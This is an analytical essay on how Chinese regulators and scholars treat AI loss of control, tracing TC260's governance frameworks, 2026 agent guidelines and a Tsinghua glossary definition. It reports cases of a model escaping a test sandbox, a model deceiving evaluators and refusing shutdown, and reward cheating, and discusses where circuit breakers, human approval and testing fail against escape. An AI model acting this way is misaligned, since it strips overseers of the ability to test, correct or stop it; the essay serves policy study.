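In measure 5.1, TC260 wants the authorities to register AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" reach a certain threshold, along with systems in particular industries, and to require safety protection for them from design to maintenance. This threshold is the framework's most useful starting point for dealing with escape, because it picks out systems by what they can do. A government that knows which developers have the most capable models can at least ask them questions. But TC260 sets no number and no method of measuring reasoning capacity. It also says the surrounding rules are meant to prevent abuse and puts them under the heading of managing AI applications, so it is unclear whether a developer would have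 to register a model it had trained but not yet put into use. The closing table does assign this measure to uncontrollable AI, as one of five general measures for all thirteen application risks. The other four are labelling and tracing AI services, training safety specialists, public education and industry self-regulation, and international cooperation.

In Measure 5.6, TC260 calls for research on explainability, covering transparency and error correction in how AI makes decisions, to prevent harm from "unintended decisions made by AI systems". This research may matter more for preventing escape than anything else in the document. If engineers could follow a model's reasoning, they could see a plan to copy itself before the model acted on it. They would not have to judge the model by its behaviour in tests, which Liu and colleagues had warned in 2021 was no guide to its later behaviour. The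 table, however, lists this research only under the flaws of models and algorithms.

The framework's guidelines for "users in key areas", such as government departments, hospitals and operators of critical infrastructure, cover human authorisation and manual fallback. Under 6.3(h), these users should supervise their AI and make sure that it operates "under human authorization" and stays subject to human control. Under 6.3(i), they should avoid relying on it completely, record when staff overrule it, investigate the disagreements, and be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. A hospital that followed these rules could return to paper records and diagnosis by doctors within the hour if its diagnostic system failed. The record of disagreements might also reveal that a system was drifting from its purpose, which an annual audit could miss.

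These rules are sensible for operational failure but much weaker against escape. The Initiative made the organisations that develop AI responsible for keeping it under human control. The nearest equivalent duty in the framework falls on customers, which makes it weaker because they can supervise a system or stop using it but cannot change or even find out what it learned in training. For example, a hospital could protect its patients by going back to paper, but the AI would still be running.

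The guidelines for developers have no instruction about human control. They do call, in 6.1(d), for "effective and reliable alignment algorithms" that keep "value and ethical risks" controllable. Alignment is the technical work of making an AI's aims match those its makers intended, and since TC260 classes uncontrollable AI as an ethical risk, the instruction could in principle cover it. I doubt the drafters intended this, because the same sentence begins with bias in models and the quality of training data, which suggests they were thinking about discrimination and offensive output. The guidelines also tell developers to test models in closed simulations and to keep the ability to return a commercial product to an earlier version. Both are standard engineering practice, and both would help if a new model behaved dangerously in the laboratory.

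### A warning or a borrowed line

The sentence on uncontrollable AI could be a serious official warning, or a phrase that the drafters picked up from the international debate without following it up. TC260 prints no references, so the wording cannot be traced to a source, but the idea was already circulating. In May 2024 *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), published in Science, warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". In July a Xinhua article, summarised by AI Safety in China, drew on that paper to discuss AI agents that might deceive people, get round safety measures and escape human control. Chinese and foreign scientists met in Venice from 5 to 8 September and called on states to set up authorities that could detect and respond to catastrophic AI risks. TC260 released its framework on 9 September.

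Borrowing is a poor objection because Chinese scientists were among the people TC260 would have borrowed from. Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan, all of Tsinghua University, co-wrote the Science paper, and signatories in Venice included people from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the company Zhipu AI. The drafters did not simply copy this group either. Bengio and colleagues describe systems that act and pursue goals on their own, but their summary of the danger does not mention self-awareness. The framework's clause on self-awareness is closer to the older Chinese discussion of strong AI.

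The charge that no regulatory action backed the framework's sentence on loss of control is stronger. The CAC was moving quickly on the risks it cared about most, and these did not include AI escaping human control. Four weeks before the release, Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the CAC, told Xinhua that the regulator planned standards for AI safety testing and emergency response. He also wanted to prevent the misuse of AI to leak personal information, spread fake information and violate intellectual property. Five days after the release, the CAC published draft rules for labelling AI-generated content, one of the subjects in the framework's governance measures.

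The sentence was probably not meant mainly for foreigners. TC260 did issue an English translation with the Chinese and stated that it wanted to promote consensus among governments. But Sheehan and Singer concluded that the 2025 version's main audience was domestic, partly because TC260 released it at Cybersecurity Week, a thoroughly Chinese event. The 2024 version came out at the same event a year earlier. A committee that wanted to impress foreign experts on AI risk would also probably not have put the passage those experts cared about at the very end of the list, under ethics.

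TC260's specialists most likely thought an escape possible enough to record but too distant to plan for, so they listed it and postponed the measures. Their account of the framework supports this explanation, since they write that control measures will need continual updating as the technology and "our perception of safety risks" change. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), a China Daily article, later described the first version as a "static list of risks". A year after that version, TC260 kept the entry on escape and added countermeasures against loss of control, which it would have had little reason to do if it had only copied the entry.

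## Framework 2.0 and the 2026 rules on AI agents

TC260 has replaced its framework every September since it published the first one. Framework 2.0 came out on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. According to Jiang's report in China Daily, the drafters wrote in the preface to Framework 2.0 that they had revised the framework so soon because breakthroughs in AI had gone "beyond expectation". They meant reasoning models, which made AI much more capable, and small open-source models, which made it much easier to install. Both developments make human control harder, because people struggle to check the work of a system that reasons better than they do, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

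### A sudden leap in intelligence

In 2024 the only cause TC260 gave for AI becoming uncontrollable was the fast development of the technology. In the 2025 entry, AI might go through "sudden, beyond-expectation 'leaps' in intelligence" (China Daily's translation) before taking the same steps as in 2024, from acquiring outside resources to contending with humans for control. TC260 still says only that it cannot rule this out. The 2025 heading is more explicit than the 2024 one because it mentions self-awareness and escape from human control (脱离人类控制).

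The idea of a leap changes what a government would have to do. If AI improves steadily, regulators can test each new model, compare it with the previous one and tighten the rules as they go. After a leap, earlier tests no longer describe the system, and safeguards added afterwards may come too late. TC260 does not explain what could set off a leap or how large it would have to be. Reasoning models had just surprised the drafters, who may have imagined a bigger surprise of the same kind.

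TC260 also moved the entry out of the application risks. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, explains in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that the new version adds a group of "derivative" risks, which cover the wider effects of mass use on society and the environment. Jiang describes the warning about self-awareness as part of this group, along with falling demand for labour, the land and water that computing centres use, and people's emotional dependence on humanlike chatbots. The new placement suits the entry better, since an AI that competed with people for control would affect all of society. But it has the same weakness as the 2024 placement, because it still treats escape as a result of how people use AI.

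### The principle of preventing loss of control

The guiding principles that open Framework 2.0 include a new one, 可信应用、防范失控 ("trustworthy application, preventing loss of control"). Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, a summary for the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, describes the principle's purpose as avoiding "uncontrollable risks to human survival and development".

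This gives loss of control far more prominence than it had at the end of the 2024 list, but doesn't make clear which kind TC260 has in mind. An AI that escaped its makers could threaten human survival, but so could a terrorist group with a nerve agent and a chatbot that followed its instructions, and Framework 2.0 covers both. The principle is best read as covering any loss of control on a large enough scale. It is stronger evidence that TC260 takes extreme outcomes seriously than that it expects machines to cause them.

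### Human decisions, circuit breakers and tests

An appendix on "Fundamental Principles for Trustworthy AI" lists human control first. In the passage Sheehan and Singer quote, it calls for a control system at "critical stages" so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". A bank could comply by having AI assess loan applications and an officer approve each loan. This works well against operational failure because the officer can refuse a loan that makes no sense. It works against escape only while the AI keeps submitting its plans for approval, and an AI could open its own account on a foreign server without doing so.

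TC260 suggests circuit breakers and one-click control for "extreme situations". An AI circuit breaker would presumably stop a system that crossed some limit, much as a stock exchange's circuit breaker automatically halts trading when prices fall too far. One-click control presumably lets an operator stop the system with a single command. Both are more specific than the emergency measures of 2024, and engineers can build them and inspectors can check that they work. But like any emergency stop, they must act before the AI copies itself to a machine its operator does not control.

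Jiang writes that the same appendix requires value alignment. In China the "values" can be political, and a company could satisfy censors with a model that avoids forbidden subjects but might still hide its aims from its developers.

Much therefore depends on testing. TC260 recommends "establishing an AI safety assessment system". Sheehan and Singer single out this recommendation as notable, but add that the science of measuring AI risk is immature everywhere and that China's evaluations of the most advanced models lag behind American ones. When version 3.0 came out, Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, said that China urgently needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of models' guardrails, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on 央广网, the website of China's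 national radio.

Tests can also fail because the system being tested escapes. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed the isolated environment in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it, according to the Reuters report *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times, 2026). Framework 2.0 recommends other precautions that don't depend on a perfect test. Geopolitechs counts more than thirty measures across a system's life, including a way to return to an earlier version during development and logs of what the system does in use. Logs would help investigators reconstruct a failure, and might reveal an escape in progress if somebody read them in time.

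### Grading by intelligence, application and scale

TC260 also introduced a five-grade risk scale: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. A system's grade depends on where people use it, how intelligent it is and how many people it reaches. Sheehan and Singer find the scheme "a bit bureaucratic". TC260 leaves the details to each industry's regulators and asks them to adapt the scheme.

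Intelligence is the most useful of these three factors for judging the risk of escape, because a system's ability to outwit its operators depends little on which industry uses it. A very capable model that a company is still testing has no customers and no settled use. If an assessor gave all three factors equal weight, that model might rank below a mediocre chatbot with a hundred million users. It would rank above the chatbot if the highest factor decided the rating.

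Ten days after releasing Framework 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal national standard on grading. SESEC gives its title as *Cybersecurity Technology – Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application*. The word "Application" suggests that the standard will cover products in use, and it might leave out models that exist only in a laboratory. If so, the doubt about the 2024 framework's registration threshold would remain.

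### Knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons

Framework 2.0 also uses 失控 in its entry on weapons knowledge. TC260 reasons that developers train models on very broad collections of text, which may include the basic science behind nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, searching other documents while they compose an answer. Extremists or terrorists could use such systems to acquire know-how, and even to design, make and use a weapon. TC260 worries that this uncontrolled spread of knowledge would undermine existing control regimes.

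The proposed remedy, as in 2024, is to keep sensitive material out of training data. This limits what a model can memorise but does little about retrieval, since the model can still read a document that its user connects to it. Open models weaken the remedy further, because anyone who downloads one can train it on the missing material. TC260 recognises part of this problem, warning that open-source models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models", but its only countermeasure is to assess more carefully how flaws pass from a base model to the systems people build on it. Sheehan and Singer call the measures on open-source models "unsatisfying", and a criminal who wants a harmful model is unlikely to submit it for assessment.

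Circuit breakers would not help here either, because they respond to abnormal behavior, and a model that accurately answers a terrorist's questions is working normally.

### Expert interpretations on the regulator's site

Chinese regulators often publish explanations by outside specialists alongside a new document. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote one for the CAC's website. Jiang reports that Wang called the revision a "major leap" in the logic of governance because its core aim had moved from simply preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Wang also said the framework protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity.

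Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the new principle must guard against runaway risks to human survival and keep AI firmly under human control. In a passage translated by Sheehan and Singer, he wrote that bringing "existential risks" into policy was one of the framework's most important changes. His examples were people using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI evolving uncontrollable behaviour. Hong therefore put uncontrolled spread and escape in one category, defined by how bad the result could be, which matches the broad reading of the principle.

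Reuters also described an expert interpretation on the CAC's site, without naming its author, that mentions a possible scenario of "AI breaking loose". The interpretation explains the principle in almost the same way as Hong does, so he may have written it, but it could also be Wang's commentary, which appeared on the same site. The phrase "AI breaking loose" is closer to 脱离人类控制 than to the vaguer 失控.

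These commentaries are good evidence that the regulator was content for Chinese readers to see loss of control discussed as a danger to humanity. They are weaker evidence of its priorities, since the CAC hosted them but did not sign them. A report by a major state-affiliated think tank, summarised by AI Safety in China, gave the risk less weight. It acknowledged that artificial general intelligence might escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it considered this unlikely in the near term. That ranking is compatible with everything TC260 wrote, since TC260 could refuse to rule out the danger and still spend most of its time on others.

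### Chinese agencies or foreign governments

Sheehan and Singer conclude that Framework 2.0 mainly addresses Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers. If it is instead mainly diplomacy, its sentences on human survival may be there to reassure foreigners. Besides its release at Cybersecurity Week, they point out that the first framework quickly led to Chinese standards. They also note that at the UN General Assembly the following week, China presented a different document, the AI+ International Cooperation Initiative, which urged other countries to copy China's plan for spreading AI through the economy. Finally, they note that Framework 2.0 does not lay the groundwork for any particular international agreement.

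There is evidence on the other side, some of which they discuss themselves. TC260 published an official English translation of Framework 2.0 and proposed that countries share information about AI threats. In the CAC's announcement, an official of China's computer emergency response centre, which organised the drafting, spoke of cross-border governance and cooperation through multilateral bodies. Geopolitechs notes that Framework 2.0 goes further than its predecessor by calling for global rules through the UN, APEC, the G20 and BRICS. Foreign specialists noticed the framework, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists it among voluntary guidance.

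On 15 September 2026, the day after version 3.0 of the framework came out, journalists asked China's foreign ministry about American researchers' warnings that AI might kill everyone. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said countries must strengthen safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control" and cited the new framework as part of China's response, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

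None of this overturns Sheehan and Singer's conclusion. Diplomats can cite a document written for engineers, and most of the framework is too technical to impress a foreign ministry. Geopolitechs also expected the CAC to concentrate on domestic regulation while a new Chinese-led organisation for AI cooperation represented China abroad. The commentaries suggest that even the few sentences on survival were not meant only for foreigners. Wang, writing for the Chinese regulator's website, and Hong, writing in Chinese, both picked out human control as one of the main changes. If TC260 had wanted only foreigners to notice the subject, Chinese specialists would have had little reason to explain it at such length to a Chinese audience.

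### The May 2026 guidelines on agents

Chinese regulators often start with voluntary guidance and later make parts of it compulsory. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites research by Zeng, Liang and Zhang on this shift from "soft law first" to a combination of guidance and binding law. The first document to follow Framework 2.0 was a set of practice guidelines for emergencies, which TC260 issued on 22 September 2025. The guidelines classify and grade AI security incidents and set out how to respond. They did not mention escape, and AI Safety in China noted that they did not explicitly address frontier risks.

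The rules addressed loss of control more directly in May 2026, when the CAC, China's economic planning agency and the industry ministry jointly issued guidelines on AI agents. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters account in The Standard, reports that the guidelines mainly require developers to get better at detecting improper behaviour by an agent, intervening, blocking it and recovering afterwards. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system weaknesses.

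The other items on that list suggest that the phrase means operational failure. An agent that books travel for a company might misread an error message and buy the same ticket repeatedly; the developer should notice, stop it and get the money back. Such a failure doesn't require an agent with aims of its own. Still, the same measures would catch some early steps of an escape. An agent that rented a server without permission would be behaving improperly, and the developer could block it without settling whether it had a motive. These practical duties probably do more to prevent escape than the framework's sentence about self-awareness, although the three agencies may not have had escape in mind.

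The guidelines also require that users be able to learn what an agent has decided on its own and keep the final say. This turns the framework's principle about humans into something individual customers can expect, but it also leaves oversight to the people least able to do it. Someone whose phone agent asks for approval sixty times a day will soon approve everything. TC260 is aware of this problem. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), its research report on safety standards for agents treats human oversight as a separate weak point, which can fail when something exploits people's cognitive limits or corrupts the interface through which they supervise. Singapore's own framework addresses this by asking organisations to decide in advance which actions need approval, such as irreversible ones, high-stakes decisions and unusual behaviour,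 an approach that is less burdensome than a general right to the final say.

The guidelines' legal force is unclear from press accounts, since Reuters calls them guidelines, policy and rules in the same coverage. Three powerful agencies published them jointly, which gives them more weight than a TC260 framework. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on the safety of agents, which Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters would be the first of its kind in the world. China's approach relies on duties for developers, official standards, security assessments and outside testing. It has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, as the American company Anthropic has.

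### Version 3.0

TC260 released the third version in Jinan at the opening of the 2026 Cybersecurity Week, again choosing a domestic event for the launch. It had worked with the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's data and technology centre, research institutes and companies, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the principle of preventing loss of control and the appendices on grading and trustworthy AI. Its English text calls the derivative risks "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another, so a search for only one term may miss relevant passages.

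The largest addition is an appendix on managing the risks of agents, which takes up about nine pages in Chinese. OhmyNews's *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), a Korean commentary, compares it to how a company manages staff. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person approves its high-risk operations. When an agent is retired, its credentials are cancelled and any processes still running are cleared. A national guidance document on agents' identities, GB/Z 185-2026, already existed. These administrative measures address escape better than anything in the earlier versions, though only for agents whose operators follow the rules. An agent with few permissions cannot easily acquire resources, and clearing leftover processes deals with copies that keep running after everyone thinks they have gone.

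The commentary also reports that version 3.0 discusses real cases, including a model that deceived its evaluators and refused an order to shut down. In 2024 TC260 had described only a future scenario, with no example of any step in it. The deception case also supports the 2021 warning by Liu Yuqing and colleagues about early tests. Li Yangchun, a deputy director at the Academy of Cyberspace Studies, told Chinese state media that testing must now change with the technology and continue throughout a system's life, and that companies' own assessments should be combined with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Outside checks matter most where a model might behave well only in its developer's familiar tests.

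Xi Jinping has also used two of the three risk categories in TC260's framework. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he asked the authorities to watch both the intrinsic and the derivative risks of AI, and said that AI should "always remain under human control". He may have taken the terms from TC260, or his advisers and the committee may use the same vocabulary.

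The preface to version 3.0 also gives a new reason for concern. TC260 writes that AI already shows a self-accelerating tendency, in which models learn and optimise on their own and improve themselves recursively (自我递归提升). It calls for attention and vigilance about whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed what humans can predict and control. TC260 leaves that question open, but it treats the self-improvement as already happening, whereas the 2024 and 2025 entries described only a possible future. The passage does not mention consciousness, which Liu and colleagues had tied to self-improvement in 2021. Without that link, regulators can try to measure self-improvement, for example by how much of the work on a company's next model is done by its current one.

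## A Tsinghua definition of loss of control, 2025

TC260 made preventing loss of control a principle of Framework 2.0 but did not define the term. Three months later Li Qiang, who directs the Military Law Institute at China University of Political Science and Law, proposed a non-binding definition in a bilingual glossary of AI risks from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). His entry on 失控 is dated 28 December 2025.

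He started from the premise that Chinese literature had no definition of loss of control for AI. The English text's wording, "no established definition", is more accurate, because Wang Yanyu's 2020 account of 失控 came close to a definition but had not become standard.

### From the dictionary to AI

Li starts from the ordinary meaning of control (控制), which is to master something and keep it within bounds. He adds, from a 2024 text on command-and-control technology, that the controller must be able to assess the thing clearly and accurately and correct it as it goes along. He defines loss of control as the absence of control and sees two dimensions in it. A person or machine may stop operating according to set rules or human wishes, or people may lose the ability to operate and manage it.

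His definition combines the two dimensions: an AI system is out of control when it fails to pursue the objectives people intended, or when people cannot effectively oversee its operation and intervene. Tsinghua CISS gives the definition in Chinese and English, and both versions use "or" (或者), so either condition is enough.

This makes the definition very broad. Under Li's wording, a translation program that garbles a contract counts as loss of control because it failed to do what people intended, even if the user notices at once and closes it. An AI that has copied itself to a server abroad also qualifies, because nobody can intervene, and so does an obedient system whose operators have lost their network connection. The definition therefore covers both operational failure and escape but gives a regulator no way to tell them apart. Li could have separated them by whether people can regain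 control and how much harm the system could do in the meantime.

Li also writes that loss of control usually shows up as abnormal operation or behaviour. This sign is useful for detecting faults but unreliable for detecting an AI that behaves well in tests to avoid correction, a danger Liu Yuqing and colleagues raised in 2021.

Below the definition, Li lists two types of loss of control, one of behaviour and one of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The second type, which he takes from Framework 2.0, does not fit his definition well. In that case the model obeys its user, and its developer may still be able to switch it off. It fits only if the definition refers to the intentions of the developer or the state, and Li does not specify whose intentions he means. The official English makes the passage harder to follow because its warning about terrorists reads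 "without insufficient management" where the Chinese has "if it cannot be effectively managed".

Li's definition leaves out escalation. Fighting could move too fast for either side even if each side's software did what its commanders intended and they could switch it off. The American counterpart, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), gives this danger its own entry, on an "out of control AI-powered military crisis". Li's colleagues do not all follow his definition. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection that CISS published six months later, the Peking University scholar Qi Haotian writes of "loss of control and escalation" on the battlefield.

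The countermeasures Li collects, mostly from Framework 2.0, suit some kinds of loss of control much better than others. Guardrails, for example, use lists of rules and trained classifiers to filter a model's inputs and outputs. They can block a question about nerve gas, but filtering text would do little about an agent that rents a server. Li also includes regular testing by developers for the risk of loss of control, which is more relevant to escape. The English text says developers "will be required" to test, but the Chinese has no such words.

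### Two tests from the law on armed groups

Li then offers two legal definitions of control "for reference". International courts developed them to decide when a state is responsible for the actions of an armed group it supports. Li does not name the cases, but both are well known among international lawyers.

The term "effective control" comes from the International Court of Justice's 1986 ruling on Nicaragua's complaint against the United States. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held that even a decisive part in this support, and in choosing targets and planning, did not make the United States responsible for the contras' crimes against civilians. It would have been responsible only if it had effective control of the operations in which the contras committed those crimes. The court did hold the United States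 responsible for its own conduct, including arming and training the rebels.

"Overall control" is a looser test. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted it in 1999, in the appeal of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb whom it had convicted of crimes against civilians. The judges needed to know whether the Bosnian Serb army had fought on behalf of Yugoslavia, because that would make the war international and bring in stricter rules. They decided that a state controls an organised armed group if it finances, trains or equips the group and also helps to plan or coordinate its military actions, even if the state did not order any particular act.

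The International Court of Justice disagreed in 2007, when it decided Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. It kept effective control as the test of a state's responsibility and accepted that overall control might suit the separate question of whether a war is international. Li presents the tests side by side and does not mention the dispute. He also defines effective control more narrowly than the court did, requiring proof that the state directly ordered the acts in question. The court accepted either instructions or effective control of the operation, which a state can have without ordering every act committed during it.

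Li proposes replacing "armed group" and "individuals or groups" with "AI system". He thinks both tests could then apply to AI by analogy.

### An agent that nobody ordered to act

Suppose a freight company uses an AI agent to book space on ships. The company pays for its servers, gives it a budget and a set of passwords, and plans its work every week. One night the agent discovers that a rival's booking system has a weak password. Without being told to by anyone at the company, it logs in and cancels the rival's reservations to free some space.

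The company has overall control of the agent because it pays for it, equips it and plans what it does. Under Li's wording of effective control, the company did not control the break-in, because nobody ordered it. The company is in roughly the same position as the United States in the Nicaragua case. Under Li's own definition, the break-in would also be a loss of control if the company had intended only lawful bookings, even if an engineer could have stopped the agent with one command.

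A company can be in charge of an agent in general and still not control a particular thing it does. Li's definition alone does not make that distinction. The distinction is useful because a regulator could hold the company responsible for running the agent and separately record the break-in as a failure of control.

Applied strictly, though, each test gives wrong results. Companies use agents so that nobody has to order every step. If control required a direct order, the freight agent would be out of control whenever it booked the cheapest ship on its own. The overall control test is too lenient. The company would still pass it if the agent were secretly preparing to copy itself to a foreign server, because the company would still be paying for the agent and planning its work.

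The analogy fails mainly because courts apply these tests after a crime, to decide who must answer for it, whereas an engineer needs to know beforehand whether anyone can stop the system. It also fails because armed groups consist of people. When a state escapes responsibility for a massacre, the killers can still stand trial, as Tadić did. No court can try the freight agent, so if the strict test cleared the company, the rival might have nobody to sue, and companies would have a reason to keep their instructions vague.

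A smaller difficulty is that the Yugoslavia tribunal applied its overall control test only to organised groups, and required specific instructions where individuals acted alone. Li does not discuss which of the two an AI system more closely resembles. It is also unclear who the sponsor would be, since one company may train a model and another may pay for it and direct it.

A different part of the 2007 judgment offers a better model. The court found that Serbia had not committed the genocide at Srebrenica but had failed in its duty to prevent it. That duty depended on how much influence Serbia had over the likely perpetrators. The equivalent test for AI would be whether the company had the means to stop its agent and used them. This is much closer to the oversight and intervention part of Li's definition than either of the tests he chose.

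### Why the two sides write glossaries

Li was writing for a project meant to help Chinese and American experts understand each other. CISS and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, have held unofficial talks on AI and national security since October 2019, with 14 rounds by June 2026. At an event transcribed in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who leads the American side, recalled that the lack of shared definitions had limited the talks from early on.

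Each side wrote its own glossary without trying to agree on a common text, and they published the first versions in August 2024. Next, in Munich in February 2025, they proposed 20 terms for AI risks and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). CISS posted Li's entry on 20 January 2026, and Brookings added one term to its glossary the same day, probably loss of control. The Brookings entry on loss of control resembles the part of Li's definition about oversight but has nothing like the part about objectives.

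Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who joined the terminology group in 2023, told the same event that everyone agreed on the need to manage AI's risks but kept returning to the question of what those risks were. Comparing definitions was a way to find out where the two sides' views differed. "It's about understanding why we define things differently", she said, as quoted in *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use* (Xu, 2025).

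Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) gives separate Chinese and American descriptions of "meaningful human control" over weapons. The Chinese experts describe it as a scholars' concept, which they take to mean that humans confirm a weapon's actions at critical points, such as before a strike. The American experts also require that operators be properly trained and have enough information to judge whether the strike is lawful. An officer who approved forty targets in ten minutes without knowing why the software had picked them might satisfy the Chinese description but would not satisfy the American one.

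Andrew Forrest, whose foundation pays for the talks, went further and credited the glossary with the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Kahl claimed only that the experts had found common ground on the principle before the presidents endorsed it. Kahl's claim is easier to believe, since governments have their own reasons for wanting control of their nuclear weapons.

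Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, argued that defining AI risk had become a new area of international competition, with countries and companies promoting the accounts that suit them. She preferred to see this competition as a necessary part of learning about an uncertain technology.

The question became more practical in September 2026, when American and Chinese officials were due to hold talks on AI. The Center for American Progress, another Washington think tank, urged them to share their concerns about "loss of control" of AI models. An American official would probably have meant an AI escaping human control, but a Chinese official who had read Li's entry could reasonably have responded with a plan to restrict what chatbots say about chemistry.

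### The March 2026 report on misuse

CISS gave far more space to people who misuse AI than to loss of control. Li's entry takes up seven pages, about half of them translation. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, a 32-page report in Chinese that the centre published in March 2026, covers how terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors could misuse AI and what this would mean for international security. None of its six essays uses the word 失控.

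In the essays, Sun Chenghao, a CISS researcher, describes how supporters of an Islamic State branch used an AI-generated newsreader to announce the attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, discusses a study by the American research organisation RAND in which three models from 2024 gave fairly accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. She sees international consensus that AI-enabled disinformation and cyberattacks are near-term risks, that weapons of mass destruction are a less likely but extremely serious one, and that meaningful human control is a red line, but she does not list AI escaping its makers' control.

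Li contributed an essay on China's domestic measures, in which he treats even the system's own misbehaviour as human misuse. He includes 奖励作弊, "reward cheating", among the ways non-state actors might abuse AI agents. Engineers normally use this term for a system that earns a high score without doing the task properly, which can happen without a malicious person.

In Xiao's essay, too, 安全 means both "safety" and "security". She reports that Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, but the two names are identical in Chinese, so she adds the new one in English. She calls the wider shift from safety to security 安全化, literally "securitisation", and regrets it because it makes cooperation harder.

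The extra space given to misuse is weak evidence that CISS considers it the greater danger. The subject came partly from the American side. Two of the six essays first appeared in English in a joint collection, *AI risks from non-state actors*, which opens with an essay by Chan that builds on remarks Kahl made at the latest round of talks. Misuse is also easier for rivals to discuss. Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at CISS, argues in the report that both countries face the same threat, that the subject is fairly technical, and that neither would be asking the other to stop developing AI. Limits on systems that might escape could require stopping development, because the most capable models are the most likely to escape.

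Loss of control appears again in the centre's June 2026 essays. Sun puts it first among the technical risks that China and the United States share, and Xiao includes it among the subjects of the unofficial talks. But the two dangers Xiao singles out for particular attention, following the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, are cyberattacks and biological weapons.

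## How security scholars treat loss of control in journal articles

Security scholars who write for Chinese journals usually discuss AI as a contest between states. They worry about losing a technological advantage, or losing control of public opinion or a military crisis. Weng Chunlu is an exception because he plans for an AI that escapes human control, and he wants the law to prevent an AI "Chernobyl". In the same year as his article, two scholars in Shanghai argued that comparisons with nuclear technology were making people too afraid of AI.

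### Control of public opinion

In 2023 Huang Rihan, a professor of journalism, and Yao Haolong, a master's student in international relations, wrote in the Journal of International Security Studies about what ChatGPT meant for national security. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, translated their article as *A Reshaped World?*, with the Chinese and English side by side.

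Huang and Yao distinguish technical power, institutional power and discursive power (话语性权力), meaning influence over what people say and believe. They argue that whoever sets a chatbot's algorithms and content preferences holds discursive power, and can spread an ideology more subtly than in any earlier contest between states. In this argument somebody always controls the machine, and the danger is that the controller may be a foreign company or government. The term 失控 ("loss of control") does not appear in their introduction or in their account of what ChatGPT can do. The faults they mention there are factual errors, including ChatGPT's habit of talking nonsense with a straight face (一本正经地胡说八道), and they expect stronger algorithms and more data to reduce them.

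In *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Arcesati and Creemers, two European specialists in Chinese technology policy, summarise the dangers Huang and Yao see. These include manipulation of public opinion, leaks of government and personal data, new military uses, easier crime, mass unemployment and a world divided into AI "haves and have-nots", but not AI escaping its makers' control. According to Arcesati, Huang and Yao want China to respond by creating regional organisations for cooperation on large models and sharing training data and technology with other countries. That could reduce dependence on American AI, but it would also put capable models in more hands, which if anything makes uncontrolled spread more likely.

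Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, describes the Chinese reaction to ChatGPT as anxiety about losing ground to the United States, combined with concern for ideological and regime security. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2025), in *生成式人工智能对国际安全的影响*, study cognitive warfare, the attempt to influence how people in other countries think. In their abstract they argue that generative AI frees propaganda from the limits of human writers, so that it can evolve quickly and pollute information for a long time. Here the propaganda gets out of hand, and they expect it to deepen confrontation and raise the risk of conflict between states. Of the senses of loss of control, this is closest to escalation, although people start the process and the AI does what they ask.

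Yang Xiaoguang, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Chen Kaihua, of the academy's university, published a broader survey in 2024 in the magazine 国家治理 (National Governance). The legal scholar Larry Catá Backer reprinted it on his blog in *To Serve Man* (Backer 2024). Yang and Chen sort the risks of AI into five groups, covering national competitiveness, technical 安全, cybersecurity, the economy and society, and ideology. They quote Xi's demand for AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable", but do not use 失控.

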